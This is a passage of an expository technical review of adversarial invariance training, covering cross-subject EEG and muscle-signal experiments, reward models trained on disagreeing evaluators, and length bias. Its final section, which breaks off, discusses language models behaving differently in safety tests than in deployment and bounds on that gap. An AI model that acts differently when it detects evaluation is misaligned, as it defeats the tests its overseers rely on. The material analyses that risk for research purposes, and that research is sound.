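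The first experiment compared the methods on handwritten digits, with six rotation angles as the domains. In one version of the data, every angle had 100 images of each digit from 5 to 9, but the number for each digit from 0 to 4 fell from 100 at the first angle to 25 at the last. Average accuracy on unseen angles was 92.3% for ordinary training, 92.6% for adversarial training, 93.3% for the control and 94.2% for AFLAC. On upright digits, AFLAC's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was higher than the control's by 3.2 points for the digits with unequal frequencies and 1.6 for the others. In a second version with a different pattern of frequencies, the differences were 3.5 and −0.1 points. A larger advantage on the digits with unequal frequencies is expected if the relation between domain and label causes the loss, but a third version with milder differences in frequency showed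 the opposite order, with advantages of 1.0 and 1.4 points.

The results on real people are less clear. Besides WISDM, the study used IEMOCAP, a collection of acted speech, where the task is to tell whether a speaker sounds happy, angry, sad or neutral. Each of the ten speakers served as the new user in turn. The table gives accuracy, with standard errors where Akuzawa and colleagues report them. The second-to-last column covers one speaker, and the last column averages their figures for the other nine.

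| Method | WISDM (16 new users) | Speech, all ten speakers | Speech, one speaker | Speech, other nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.0 ± 0.4 | 62.4 | 76.6 ± 0.4 | 60.9 |
| Adversarial training | 83.8 ± 0.3 | 60.3 | 47.2 ± 0.7 | 61.7 |
| Control (full invariance) | 83.7 ± 0.3 | 63.3 | 64.7 ± 1.7 | 63.2 |
| AFLAC | 84.4 ± 0.3 | 64.0 | 74.3 ± 1.3 | 62.9 |

On WISDM, AFLAC scores 0.6 points higher than adversarial training, but the standard error of the difference is about 0.4, so the gap could easily be due to chance. CIDDG also scored 84.4%, with a standard error of 0.4.

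On speech, the averages depend heavily on one speaker, whose accuracy fell by 29 points under adversarial training. Without that speaker, adversarial training would be slightly better than ordinary training, and the control slightly better than AFLAC. The relation between speaker and emotion doesn't explain the drop very well. Akuzawa and colleagues estimated I(D; Y) on the training data at 0.045 when this speaker was the new user. It was higher, at 0.120, for two other speakers, yet adversarial training stayed within about a point of ordinary training for both.

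A badly chosen λ may have contributed. In one of their tests, the methods that aim for full invariance lost a lot of accuracy when λ exceeded 10, but validation still selected such a value. AFLAC was less sensitive to λ, which helps when the designer has no labels from the new user. However, adversarial training sometimes beat AFLAC at a well-chosen λ. Akuzawa and colleagues suggest that giving up some accuracy on the training users can help with new ones, which AFLAC isn't designed to do.

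These experiments are now mainly of historical interest because the encoders for motion and speech had only three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. But the theorems don't depend on the network, and later work on brain recordings shows how severe the conflict can be.

### Real differences and identity shortcuts

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. EEG classifiers often perform poorly on new people, which researchers usually attribute to differences in anatomy, electrode placement and brain activity. *What Causes Performance Degradation in Cross-Subject EEG Classification?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates these differences from another cause, which is that the model identifies the person and predicts the label it learned for them.

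The second cause depends on how labels relate to people. If the task is to tell whether someone is imagining moving their fists or their feet, each person supplies examples of both, so knowing who they are doesn't help much. In Parkinson's disease detection, however, each person has only one label, so a model can score well in training by recognising individuals.

Wang and colleagues trained the same network on several tasks and divided the data in two ways. In one, recordings from the same person could appear in both the training and the test data. In the other, nobody in the test data appeared in the training data. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over five runs.

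| Task | Labels per person | People in both sets | New people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three types of stimulus | several | 67.6 | 65.8 |
| Imagined fists or feet | several | 66.0 | 65.4 |
| Two types of stimulus (Parkinson's dataset) | several | 65.3 | 64.4 |
| Alzheimer's, another dementia or neither | one | 97.7 | 47.9 |
| Parkinson's or healthy | one | 98.6 | 60.2 |
| Parkinson's or healthy (same dataset as the two stimuli) | one | 98.4 | 67.7 |

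The third and last rows are the most informative pair because they use the same 50 people. Differences between these people affect both tasks, but the score fell by 0.9 points on the stimulus task and by 30.7 on the disease task. The network could also identify which of the 50 people a recording came from, with an F1 score of 98.6.

Wang and colleagues then shuffled the diagnoses among the people, so that each person still had one diagnosis but it was unrelated to their health. When the same people appeared in training and testing, the F1 score hardly changed, falling from 98.4 to 98.2. On new people it fell to 49.6, which is chance level. A model could therefore score highly on people it had trained on without learning anything about the disease. When the researchers instead shuffled the stimulus labels among individual recordings, the score fell to about chance both on new people and on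 people who had appeared in training.

Training against a discriminator that recognises people can remove an identity shortcut, but full invariance would also remove the information needed to predict the diagnosis. Suppose half of 50 people have Parkinson's. Because the person determines the diagnosis, D contains all the information about the label Y, so I(D; Y) = H(Y) = 1 bit. If Z has the same distribution for every person, it has the same distribution for patients and healthy people, so it can't predict the disease. Invariance within each diagnosis avoids this. For example, the AFLAC target for a healthy person's recording would be an equal probability for each of the 25 healthy people and zero for every patient.

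In tasks with several labels per person, full invariance isn't self-defeating in this way, but Wang and colleagues found little for it to recover, since performance dropped by less than two points on new people in all three tests. They used only one network, and the drop may be larger elsewhere. *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (Li, Yan and colleagues, April 2026), a survey that shares several authors with the study, describes such tasks as suffering heavily from differences between people, because the same mental state can look different in different brains.

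The survey lists seven adversarial methods for EEG, including ordinary gradient reversal and versions that also pull together recordings with the same label. All seven come from work on emotions, imagined movement or seizures, where each person supplies several labels. Li and colleagues caution against comparing the methods' published scores. Laboratories clean the signals differently, exclude different participants and split people differently between training and testing, and these choices can affect accuracy as much as the methods do. Even a comparison within one paper can favour the new method if the results are sensitive to such choices. The 2025 EEG Foundation Challenge is one attempt to fix this. It has recordings from over 3,000 people, and its organisers run the submitted models themselves.

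Li and colleagues also criticise the common practice of pooling everyone in the training set into one source domain and matching that pool to a new person. Two people in the pool may differ from each other as much as either differs from the new person. If an encoder could map everyone in the training set to the same features, it should already work reasonably well on a new person without being matched to them.

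### The average user and the worst one

A more recent test of adversarial training uses muscle signals. Electrodes on the skin of the forearm record the muscles' electrical activity, and a model predicts which hand gesture the person is making. The signals vary so much with anatomy and electrode position that other researchers have used them to identify people.

*Conservative Subject Invariant EMG-based Gesture Recognition* (Rafiei and Mousavi, 2026) tested a method that combines three losses. The first is the usual label loss for gestures. The second comes from a discriminator that tries to identify the person, and its gradient is reversed before it reaches the encoder. The third is a triplet loss, which compares three recordings at a time. It penalises the encoder unless two recordings of the same gesture, typically from different people, are closer together by a set margin than recordings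 of different gestures.

The method also adjusts λ during training. It sets λ to roughly

gesture loss / discriminator loss

smoothed over time and kept within fixed limits, when the gesture loss itself has weight 1. With 35 training people, a discriminator that can only guess has a loss of ln 35 ≈ 3.6, so a gesture loss of 0.5 gives λ ≈ 0.14. As the model gets better at recognising gestures, λ falls, which prevents the invariance penalty from dominating late in training.

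Rafiei and Mousavi used two public datasets: UCI (36 people, six gestures) and NinaPro DB5 (ten people, ten gestures). They tested on each person in turn after training on the others. The table compares the full method with the same network trained on the gesture loss alone, and with a version that adds only the discriminator, at λ = 0.1.

| Dataset | Training | Average accuracy | Worst user | Best user |
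|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI | Gesture loss only | 81.8% | 36.7% | 98.4% |
| UCI | With discriminator | 81.7% | 38.2% | 96.7% |
| UCI | Full method | 84.5% | 22.4% | 97.5% |
| DB5 | Gesture loss only | 60.9% | 47.1% | 65.5% |
| DB5 | With discriminator | 61.5% | 48.9% | 66.1% |
| DB5 | Full method | 61.4% | 59.1% | 62.8% |

Adding the discriminator alone made almost no difference to the average. The full method raised the average on UCI by nearly three points, but accuracy for the worst user fell to 22.4%, not far above the 17% expected from random guessing. On DB5, the average barely moved, but the worst user's accuracy rose by 12 points and the best user's fell by almost three. DB5 includes only ten people, so this more even result needs confirmation on a larger dataset.

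Rafiei and Mousavi emphasise larger gains, from a published 78.2% to 84.5% on UCI and from 41.3% to 61.4% on DB5. Their network achieves much of the UCI improvement, and nearly all of the DB5 improvement, without any invariance penalty. Many gains published before DomainBed had the same weakness.

Rafiei and Mousavi suspect that some people's gestures remain so hard to recognise because of the network's inputs. The network receives four simple statistics from each electrode, such as the average strength of the signal, and for some people these may not contain enough information to distinguish the gestures. If so, a penalty on the features cannot supply the missing information.

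An average can hide failures like the one on UCI, but the accuracy for the single worst user is unstable, since one loose electrode could determine it. The WILDS benchmark uses a compromise in its Amazon reviews task, where each domain is a reviewer and the model predicts a review's star rating. The score is the accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile, so about nine reviewers in ten get at least that accuracy. In a dataset of 36 people, this would be roughly the fourth-worst user. Invariance can help such a reviewer if the model has trouble with their unusual vocabulary, but not if they give three stars where others would give five for the same words, because that is a difference in P(Y|X).

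### Keeping information about the user

A model can also adapt to each user instead of removing the differences between them. A stroke patient may activate muscles in an unusual order to make a gesture, and Rafiei and Mousavi point out that removing this personal pattern could make recognition worse. They also expect someone who will wear the same prosthetic hand for years to benefit from a model that learns their signals. They see an invariant model as a reasonable default for people who haven't calibrated the device.

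Some designs keep both shared and specialised features. *Aligning Shared and Routed Experts for Cross-Subject EEG Generalization* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines one network used for everyone with five specialist networks. For each recording, a router selects one specialist by comparing the signal's features with a learned prototype for each. One training penalty encourages routing all of a person's recordings to the same specialist, and another encourages spreading recordings about evenly across the specialists. The model needs no labels or identity for a new person, because the router uses only the signal. The final prediction is the average of the shared network's output and the selected specialist's.

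During training, each half also learns from the other. The loss for an example in the shared half gets the weight

1 + exp(shared loss − specialist loss)

and the specialist half uses the same formula with the two losses swapped. An example that only one half finds hard therefore counts for more in that half's training.

Zhang and colleagues argue for the design by comparing how much data each half needs. They measure a modular network's difficulty as the number of modules multiplied by the number of examples its hardest module needs. Five specialists and a router make six modules, provided the router's job is no harder than a specialist's. By this measure, the shared network is better unless people's signals differ so much that it needs more than six times as many examples to learn the whole task as the hardest specialist needs. Nobody knows this ratio in advance, which is a reason to train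 both.

The method beat the best competing network by 0.6 to 3.6 points on new people in each of seven EEG datasets. The datasets cover imagined movement, sleep stages and which of two speakers a listener is attending to. The table shows how each part of the method contributed on two of the listening datasets, where guessing would score 50%.

| Version | KUL (16 people) | DTU (18 people) |
|---|---|---|
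| Shared network only | 79.4% | 57.2% |
| Specialists only | 79.9% | 57.0% |
| Both, trained separately and averaged | 80.8% | 57.8% |
| Full method | 81.7% | 58.3% |

On both datasets, averaging two separately trained halves gave more than half of the improvement over the shared network. Averaging two models often helps even when neither contains user-specific information, so keeping user information may account for only a small part of the gain. The shared network also has no adversarial penalty, so the experiment doesn't directly test specialists against invariance.

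A designer who can ask new users for a few labelled examples can more simply train a model on many people and then fine-tune it on each new one. Li and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Fahimi and co-authors in which fine-tuning a pretrained network on a small fraction of a new person's EEG data significantly improved on using the network unchanged. Calibration doesn't have to change much of the model, and one recent method updates only 0.1% of the parameters while keeping the main network fixed. Another shares most of the network among patients but gives each their own output layer, which is useful when surgeons have implanted electrodes in different places. Personalised reward models apply the same idea to people's preferences.

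Some methods need no labels from the new user, only a short recording at rest. The model subtracts this baseline, or divides by its frequency spectrum, on the assumption that people differ more in their resting signals than in how those signals change during a task. These methods use the new user's own data to remove a personal difference, whereas an adversarial encoder applies the same transformation to every user.

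Another group of methods in the survey by Li and colleagues does the reverse of adversarial training. CLOCS and its successors learn similar features for recordings from the same person and dissimilar features for recordings from different people. According to the survey, recent evaluations found that grouping features by person helps with later tasks, which is difficult to reconcile with the view that identity is only a nuisance. Li and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that a classifier can more easily separate identity from the task when the features represent identity clearly.

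The last option is to record many more people. With only a few dozen training users, a model can easily reduce its training loss by memorising individuals, and a new user may resemble none of them. Both problems should shrink as the number of users grows. Meta took this approach with a wristband that reads muscle signals. *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction* (Kaifosh and Reardon, 2025) describes the device in *Nature*. According to heise online's *Meta turns the wrist into a computer interface*, Meta trained the model on data from more than 6,500 people and claims it works for a broad section of the population without individual calibration. Users wrote a median of about 21 words per minute by tracing letters. The average on a phone keyboard is about 36, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, *テクノロジー:ブレスレットが手ぶりをコンピューターのコマンドに変換する* (2025).

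Meta's training group was about 180 times the size of the UCI one. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of users, because the wristband, tasks and model also differ. Few organisations can afford to record thousands of people, but Meta has released more than 100 hours of recordings from 300 participants. Other researchers could use them to train on increasing numbers of users, with and without an invariance penalty, and see whether the penalty still makes a difference.

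## What happens when evaluators disagree about the right label?

When evaluators disagree about a response, a model that doesn't know whose judgement it is predicting must be wrong for at least one of them. Invariance can still help if the evaluators apply one standard to material in different languages or styles. Both situations are common in language model training, which relies on the judgements of many people.

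### Preferences as labels

Developers usually collect these judgements as comparisons. An evaluator reads a prompt x and two responses, and chooses the better response. A reward model learns from the choices to give each response y a score r(x, y), and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses that score well. The Bradley–Terry model links scores to choices:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

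where σ is the logistic function. As in DANN, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, which here is the evaluator's choice. If two responses score 1.2 and 0.2, the model gives the first a 73% chance of winning. The loss is 0.31 if the evaluator chose it and 1.31 otherwise.

If 70% of evaluators choose the first response, the average loss is lowest when its score is ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 higher than the second's. The model therefore represents a split between people as a mild preference. An even split gives a difference of zero, which is also what the model would learn if everyone found the two responses equally good.

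### The disagreement bound

Suppose evaluators A and B judge the same 100 pairs of responses and choose differently on 30 of them. A model that sees only the prompt and the responses gives one answer per pair, so it is wrong for exactly one evaluator on each disputed pair. Following A's choices everywhere gives no errors for A and 30 for B, and siding with each of them half the time gives 15 errors each. In general, if δ is their rate of disagreement,

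ε_A + ε_B = δ + 2 × (share of pairs where they agree and the model is wrong) ≥ δ

With δ = 30%, the model's average accuracy for the two evaluators can't exceed 85%.

The disagreement bound also applies to ordinary training, which hides the evaluator's identity just as invariance does, whereas the base-rate bound applies only when the features are invariant. Base rates are rarely a problem in comparisons, because if the software shuffles the order of the responses, every evaluator chooses the first one about half the time. The base-rate bound is then zero, but δ can be anything up to 100%.

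An ordinary model can sometimes get around the bound by guessing who the evaluator is. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes medical experts who ask about specialised topics and prefer detailed technical answers. A model can learn to give technical answers to technical prompts, which suits the experts without affecting other users much. The strategy fails when a patient asks a technical question and wants a plain answer. A penalty on evaluator information would discourage the strategy in both cases.

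When there are many evaluators, the harm from disagreement depends on how they split. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) describe a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. Always giving the majority's answer means that 49% of people never get the one they prefer, while choosing at random in those proportions gives everyone the wrong answer for them about half the time.

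They also compare the highest possible accuracy with and without knowledge of the user. Let p(h) be the probability that user h prefers the first response. A model that doesn't know the user can have an accuracy of at most max(E[p], 1 − E[p]), while one that does can reach E[max(p, 1 − p)]. If half of users choose the first response 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, these limits are 55% and 85%. The remaining 15% comes from inconsistency in people's own choices, so even a personal model for each evaluator would not account for all of the disagreement.

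### Transfer under a shared standard

Invariance is more likely to work when evaluators keep the same standard and only the material changes. Someone who prefers the clearer of two English answers about tenancy law would probably prefer the same answer in Korean. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) introduces a method for this case called DIAL (Domain Invariant Alignment for Language), which needs labelled comparisons from a source domain and unlabelled prompts and responses from the target.

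DIAL takes a small language model, Gemma-2b, and replaces its final layer with two heads that share the same 2,048 features. The reward head is a single linear layer that scores responses. The critic head is a small network that estimates the Wasserstein distance between source and target features. Training alternates between them:

- The critic updates its estimate of the distance.
- The language model changes its features to reduce that distance.
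- The reward head and the language model together minimise the Bradley–Terry loss on the source comparisons.

Matching should be safer here than in the spam example. Each comparison has one preferred and one rejected response, so if the target responses also come in pairs, half of the responses in each domain are "preferred".

Wu and Choudhury tested four kinds of transfer. The table compares DIAL with a reward model trained only on source labels, the better of two alternative methods, and a model trained on target labels, which serves as a rough upper bound. One alternative also trains the network to write the preferred source responses, and the other trains it to predict the next word of target text. The first two rows are averages over three Reddit forums, on legal advice, science and simple explanations.

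| Transfer | Source labels only | Better rival | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English → Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1% | 61.7% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Formal → informal writing | 67.1% | 65.3% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| Ten labelled examples → full dataset | 84.5% | 74.8% | 92.0% | 99.9% |
| Argument fragments → whole essays (rank correlation) | 0.508 | 0.562 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

DIAL did as well across languages as a model trained on target labels, although a model trained on both source and target labels did slightly better, at 67.9%. But the test guaranteed a shared standard, because the Korean, Thai and Chinese posts were machine translations of the English ones, with the same labels. The formal posts were likewise a language model's rewrites of the informal ones. These results are good evidence that matching can bridge a difference in language or style, but we can't tell from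 them what would happen if Korean readers preferred different answers.

In the third test, the source and target came from the same safety dataset, so there was no real change of domain. DIAL had only ten labelled examples and used 130,000 unlabelled ones to find the boundary between good and bad responses. Its accuracy ranged from 85% to 97%, depending on which ten labelled examples it received.

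DIAL did poorly on the essay test, the only one where the task itself changed. The source data were fragments of student essays, such as a thesis or a rebuttal, of roughly 10 to 100 words, and the target data were complete essays of 200 to 600 words. DIAL closed only about a seventh of the gap between source labels and target labels. One rival had a slightly higher rank correlation, though DIAL was slightly ahead on ordinary correlation (0.577 against 0.567). Wu and Choudhury suspect that the tasks are too different for their features to align well. The standard may also have changed, since a good essay needs an overall structure that nobody can judge from a fragment. If so, better alignment would not have closed the gap.

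The researchers also used DIAL during reinforcement learning. As a language model trains, its responses become less like those the evaluators compared, and the reward model becomes less reliable. After each round, the researchers treated the newest responses as an unlabelled target domain and adapted the reward model to them. On prompts that sound dangerous but may be harmless, such as how to "kill" a Python process, the language model improved faster and did better on held-out prompts. But this use brings back the base-rate problem. As the language model improves, it produces a growing share of good responses, while the source data stay half preferred and half rejected, so matching the two domains exactly would make some good responses look bad. The researchers gave the domain penalty a weight of only 0.01, which may have kept this effect small.

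### What the DIAL theorem leaves out

Wu and Choudhury support the method with a bound on the target error:

target error ≤ source error + (K/2) × W

Here W is the Wasserstein distance between source and target inputs, and K limits how quickly the reward can change with the input. The error on a comparison is σ(loser's score − winner's score), which is close to 0 when the model strongly prefers the right response. The theorem assumes a single true reward function f for both domains, so it has no term for disagreement between the two domains' evaluators.

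Even a single f isn't enough, because f depends on the prompt and can rank the same responses differently in the two domains. For example, a source prompt and a target prompt could be 0.01 apart and have the same two responses, which lie 3 apart. With K = 1, the reward model can score the responses 3 and 0. If f favours the first response in the source and the second in the target, the error is 0.047 in the source and 0.953 in the target, but the theorem bounds the target error at 0.052. The proof fails because it compares the responses' positions in the two domains without accounting for which response won. Repairing it would require assuming that evaluators in both domains rank nearby pairs the same way. The older bounds of Ben-David and Zhao and their colleagues include a term for violations of this assumption.

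The theorem also uses the distance between inputs, which training can't change, whereas DIAL reduces the distance between features. As with DANN, the encoder can match the domains by aligning good responses in one with bad responses in the other.

Wu and Choudhury illustrate such a failure with a puzzle in which the model must pick the odd one out from five foods. The source has four fruits and one vegetable, and the target has four vegetables and one fruit. A reward for "not a fruit" is therefore always right in the source and always wrong in the target. They warn that DIAL could match the features and still learn this reward, and suggest using more varied target data.

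In their experiments with five categories of food, though, DIAL improved on source-only training in all 20 transfers. Average accuracy rose from 32% to 56% (chance is 20%). The domain penalty probably helped because exactly one food in five is the right answer in every category. "Not a fruit" is true of one food in five on the fruit lists but at least four in five on the others, so a critic can detect the difference.

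### Hiding the objective from the features

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied evaluators with different standards, using Anthropic's dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness evaluators mostly wrote ordinary requests, while the harmlessness evaluators wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The type of prompt therefore matches the evaluator's objective in the original data, so a reward model trained on that data never learns how a helpfulness evaluator would judge answers to a harmful prompt.

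Siththaranjan and co-authors had already added synthetic labels to this dataset, so that every pair had a label for each objective. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could therefore vary how often prompt type and objective matched, from 50% of the training comparisons (no relation) to 100% (the original situation). They trained three models on fixed features from Llama-3-8B, each with 30,000 comparisons, and told each model which objective applied:

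- The base model receives the objective as an extra input.
- The two-headed model computes a shared representation Z, then scores the response with a separate head for each objective.
- The adversarial model adds a discriminator that tries to predict the objective from Z, with gradient reversal and λ = 1.

The adversary is meant to remove the prompt type from Z. Collected data wouldn't normally include a label for prompt type, so the discriminator uses the objective as a substitute. The table gives accuracy on mismatched pairs, such as a harmful prompt judged for helpfulness.

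| Training prompts that match the objective | Base | Two heads | Two heads with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The adversary helped most at 80% and 90%, where it added about 2.7 points to the two-headed model. At those levels the shortcut usually worked, but the data still contained some counterexamples. At 100% there were none, and the adversary made no real difference. Adversarial training didn't reduce accuracy on matched pairs, where scores were 0.3 to 0.5 points higher with it than without it.

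The design avoids the disagreement bound because only the shared features are invariant to the objective. The model still selects a head based on the objective, so it can give a helpfulness evaluator and a harmlessness evaluator different answers about the same pair. With a single head on the same features, it would have to give both evaluators the same answer.

Hiding the prompt type can still be harmful if the type affects what counts as a good response. Information about the prompt alone cancels out of a comparison when it adds the same amount to both scores, but Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that it rarely does, since summaries and stories have different ideal lengths. Say the reward is −(c − ideal)², where c is how concise the response is, and the ideal is 0.8 for summaries and 0.3 for stories. Of two responses with c = 0.7 and c = 0.4, the first is the better summary and the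 second the better story. A reward model that can't distinguish the tasks must misrank the two responses for one of them.

Changing how people collect the data can help as much as adding the adversary. With randomly assigned prompts (the 50% row), the two-headed model without an adversary scored 62.9%, higher than the adversarial model at any match rate of 70% or more. The method also requires a known objective for every comparison. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that real users' objectives are usually hidden and suggest asking people to explain their choices.

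### Keeping the evaluator's identity

If evaluators' standards vary too much for a few objective labels, a model can learn a separate description of each person. An annotator embedding is a list of numbers that a model learns for each evaluator and uses as an additional input. Barreto and colleagues propose a particularly simple version, the reward-feature model, in which the numbers are weights on a shared set of features:

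r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) lists the response's features and w_h is how much person h likes or dislikes each one, so the model can be right for two people who prefer different responses. Suppose two responses differ by +2 in detail and −1 in warmth. Someone with weights of 1 for detail and 0.5 for warmth has a score difference of 1.5 and prefers the first with probability 82%. Someone with weights of 0.2 and 1.5 has a difference of −1.1 and prefers the first with probability 25%.

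The designer trains φ and the evaluators' weights together on comparisons labelled with who made each choice. For a new person, the designer freezes φ and fits only that person's weights by logistic regression, which needs few examples.

To test the method, Barreto and colleagues created artificial evaluators who liked or disliked each of 13 measurable traits, such as a response's length or its number of adverbs. The reward model learned features from these evaluators' choices on about 61,000 comparisons. Given ten labelled comparisons from each of 500 new evaluators, it correctly predicted about 70% of their other choices.

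The most informative comparison used an ordinary reward model, trained on the same choices without evaluator identities. Refitting its last layer for each new person gave no noticeable improvement over leaving it unchanged. Its features had apparently lost the differences on which people disagreed, so a few labels could not recover them later. Using an adversary to actively remove evaluator information, rather than just omitting evaluator identities, would presumably have made the problem worse.

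More complex ways of personalising also did badly. Networks with many adjustable parameters per person could not learn from ten examples. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the ten examples in their prompts, performed at chance, though both are now old models. For evaluators who had appeared in training, the reward-feature model scored 61.6%, and variational preference learning, which infers an embedding from a person's past choices, scored 61.5%.

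Artificial evaluators with independent likes and dislikes probably make personalisation look better than it would with real people. In a second test, Barreto and colleagues used eight or ten existing reward models as the evaluators, because those models reflect the preferences of real groups. The reward-feature model matched or beat the non-personalised one in most cases. But they had removed every comparison on which two or fewer evaluators disagreed with the majority, which favours a method designed for disagreement. They also prove that when everyone agrees, a model that ignores who the evaluator is needs no more data than a personalised one, and often needs less.

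Their theory also suggests how to collect labels. For a fixed model, the typical gap between its loss on the collected data and its loss on the whole population is roughly proportional to

√((V_within/n + V_between)/m)

where m is the number of evaluators and n the number of comparisons from each. V_within is how much the loss varies between one person's comparisons, and V_between how much the average loss varies between people. Take V_within = 0.05, V_between = 0.02 and a budget of 10,000 comparisons. One comparison from each of 10,000 people gives a gap about five times smaller than 100 comparisons from each of 100 people. Asking the same 100 people more questions could never remove the V_between term. A single comparison reveals little about one person's weights, though, so in practice a designer would want a few from each.

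### Invariance to length and style

Developers also use invariance to remove traits of the response they consider irrelevant, especially length. Evaluators often choose longer responses, so the reward model learns to favour length, and the language model then learns to write longer responses whether or not the extra text adds anything.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) treats length as the domain. It sorts responses into bins by length and adds λ times the MMD between the bins' rewards to the Bradley–Terry loss. This creates the base-rate conflict if long responses are better on average. A second version, which is a form of conditional invariance, compares preferred responses only with other preferred responses, and rejected responses only with other rejected ones. It still allows long responses to score higher on average if evaluators prefer more of them.

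In the length experiment, language models trained using either version won more comparisons than those trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. As λ rose, the reward models ranked shorter responses higher. This corrects a bias towards length, but a large enough λ would create a bias towards brevity.

Their experiment on product and film reviews measured accuracy more directly. They filtered the training reviews so that every positive one mentioned a particular concept, such as food or music, which made the concept a misleading sign of approval. The table shows the final language model's accuracy on reviews that mention the concept, averaged over three concepts per dataset, with the average size of the remaining bias in brackets.

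| Reviews | Ordinary reward model | Marginal penalty | Penalty within preferred and rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70.1% (13.9) | 97.7% (3.8) | 98.6% (0.6) |
| IMDB | 73.9% (18.2) | 88.0% (11.7) | 57.6% (6.2) |
| Amazon shoes | 67.0% (9.9) | 65.3% (2.3) | 82.4% (1.8) |

The conditional version reduced bias the most on all three datasets, but it lowered accuracy on IMDB by 16 points. The theory doesn't predict this, since conditional invariance should be less harmful than marginal invariance. Wang and colleagues leave the trade-off for future work. The marginal version slightly reduced accuracy on the Amazon reviews and raised it elsewhere, so a designer couldn't predict from these results which version would suit a new dataset.

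Other methods don't require the designer to name the irrelevant trait. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split a response's features into two parts and compute the reward from only one. An adversary is trained to predict the reward from the other part, and gradient reversal trains the encoder to prevent this. This training alone doesn't remove the influence of length on the reward. If length predicts evaluators' choices, the adversary can use it, so the training favours moving length out of the unused part and into the part that determines the reward. A separate penalty on how much information the reward part holds has to keep length out.

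On maths problems, the method's average reward hardly changed with solution length, with a standard deviation of only 0.03 across length groups. The ordinary reward model, surprisingly, gave longer solutions lower rewards. Accuracy at picking the better solution rose from 75.5% to 81.7% on the school-level problems of GSM8K but fell from 60.2% to 58.4% on the harder MATH problems. Hard problems may need longer solutions, so length could have helped identify the better solution there. But two rival methods also lost accuracy on MATH, and Yang and colleagues don't connect the fall with length. The language model trained with the new reward model also solved more MATH problems, 56.1% against 50.1%, so the reward model's lower accuracy seems to have done no harm.

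In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) teach a reward model invariance by adding training examples. A language model rewrites responses to make them better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy, and the reward model learns from these pairs what should matter. Other examples place two responses under an unrelated question and label them a tie, because neither answers it. The loss on a tie is lowest when the scores are equal, so the reward model learns not to give a higher score for length or polish alone. It can still score a longer answer higher for being clearer when the answer is relevant.

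With Srivastava and colleagues' strongest base model, average accuracy on the RewardBench test rose from 81.2% to 87.8%, mostly through gains in safety and reasoning. Accuracy on ordinary chat fell by between 0.3 and 1.5 points in all six combinations of base model and training method. These falls are too small to support much of a conclusion, and chat scores were already above 92%, but style may matter more to evaluators in chat than elsewhere. Srivastava and colleagues also tried labelling a response and its paraphrase as a tie, but they caution that a paraphrase can accidentally change quality as well as style.

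These results don't show how much accuracy a length-invariant model loses where length reflects quality, because the main experiments in the three papers don't separate pairs in which the better response is longer from pairs in which it is shorter. An experiment by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar on two other traits, truthfulness and instruction-following, suggests why this separation matters. They trained ordinary reward models on responses in which the two traits were correlated to different degrees, then tested them on pairs where one response was better on one trait and worse on the other. Accuracy on these pairs fell from 64.5% with no correlation in training to 57.8% with a correlation of 0.9. It fell by less than two points on pairs like those in training, so an ordinary test would barely have shown the problem.

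Whether length is irrelevant also depends on the evaluator. Some of the artificial evaluators in Barreto and colleagues' experiments liked long responses and others disliked them, as real people do. A reward model that ignores length can't match either preference, but one with a separate weight on length for each evaluator could match both, with a weight of zero for anyone who doesn't care about length.

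## Can invariance make a language model behave the same in tests and in use?

Invariance training can make a language model behave more similarly in tests and in use, but so far it hasn't done so reliably. The most direct evidence comes from two small models whose differences in behaviour were built in deliberately. In this section, the domains are testing and deployment, and the label is the right response to a request.

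### What a test result assumes

Suppose a model refuses all 1,000 harmful requests in a safety test. By the same calculation as for hospitals, the developer can be 95% confident that the model's true failure rate is below 0.3%. This figure applies to deployment only if the test requests resemble the ones users will send and the model responds to any given request in the same way in both settings. If only the first assumption fails, the developer can reweight the test results, as with covariate shift. If the second fails, the test puts no limit on the failure rate in deployment, however many requests it includes.

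Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, limits the possible difference between the two settings using the information a conversation carries about which one it belongs to:

|risk in tests − risk in deployment| ≤ B × √(2I)

Here risk is the average loss, B is the largest possible loss, and I is the information in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and the setting can be identified correctly from the conversation 60% of the time, I is about 0.02 and the failure rates can differ by at most 20 percentage points.

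The formula holds only if tests and deployment get equal weight. If 1% of conversations are tests, the mutual information I can't exceed 0.056 nats, so the formula would limit the difference in failure rates to 33 percentage points. But a model could still fail in every deployed conversation and in no test, a difference of 100 points. The proof also assumes that the same response counts as equally harmful in both settings.

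Training can change how much of the information in a conversation reaches the features the model uses to compute its response, though the conversation itself still contains the same information.

### Do models represent the difference?

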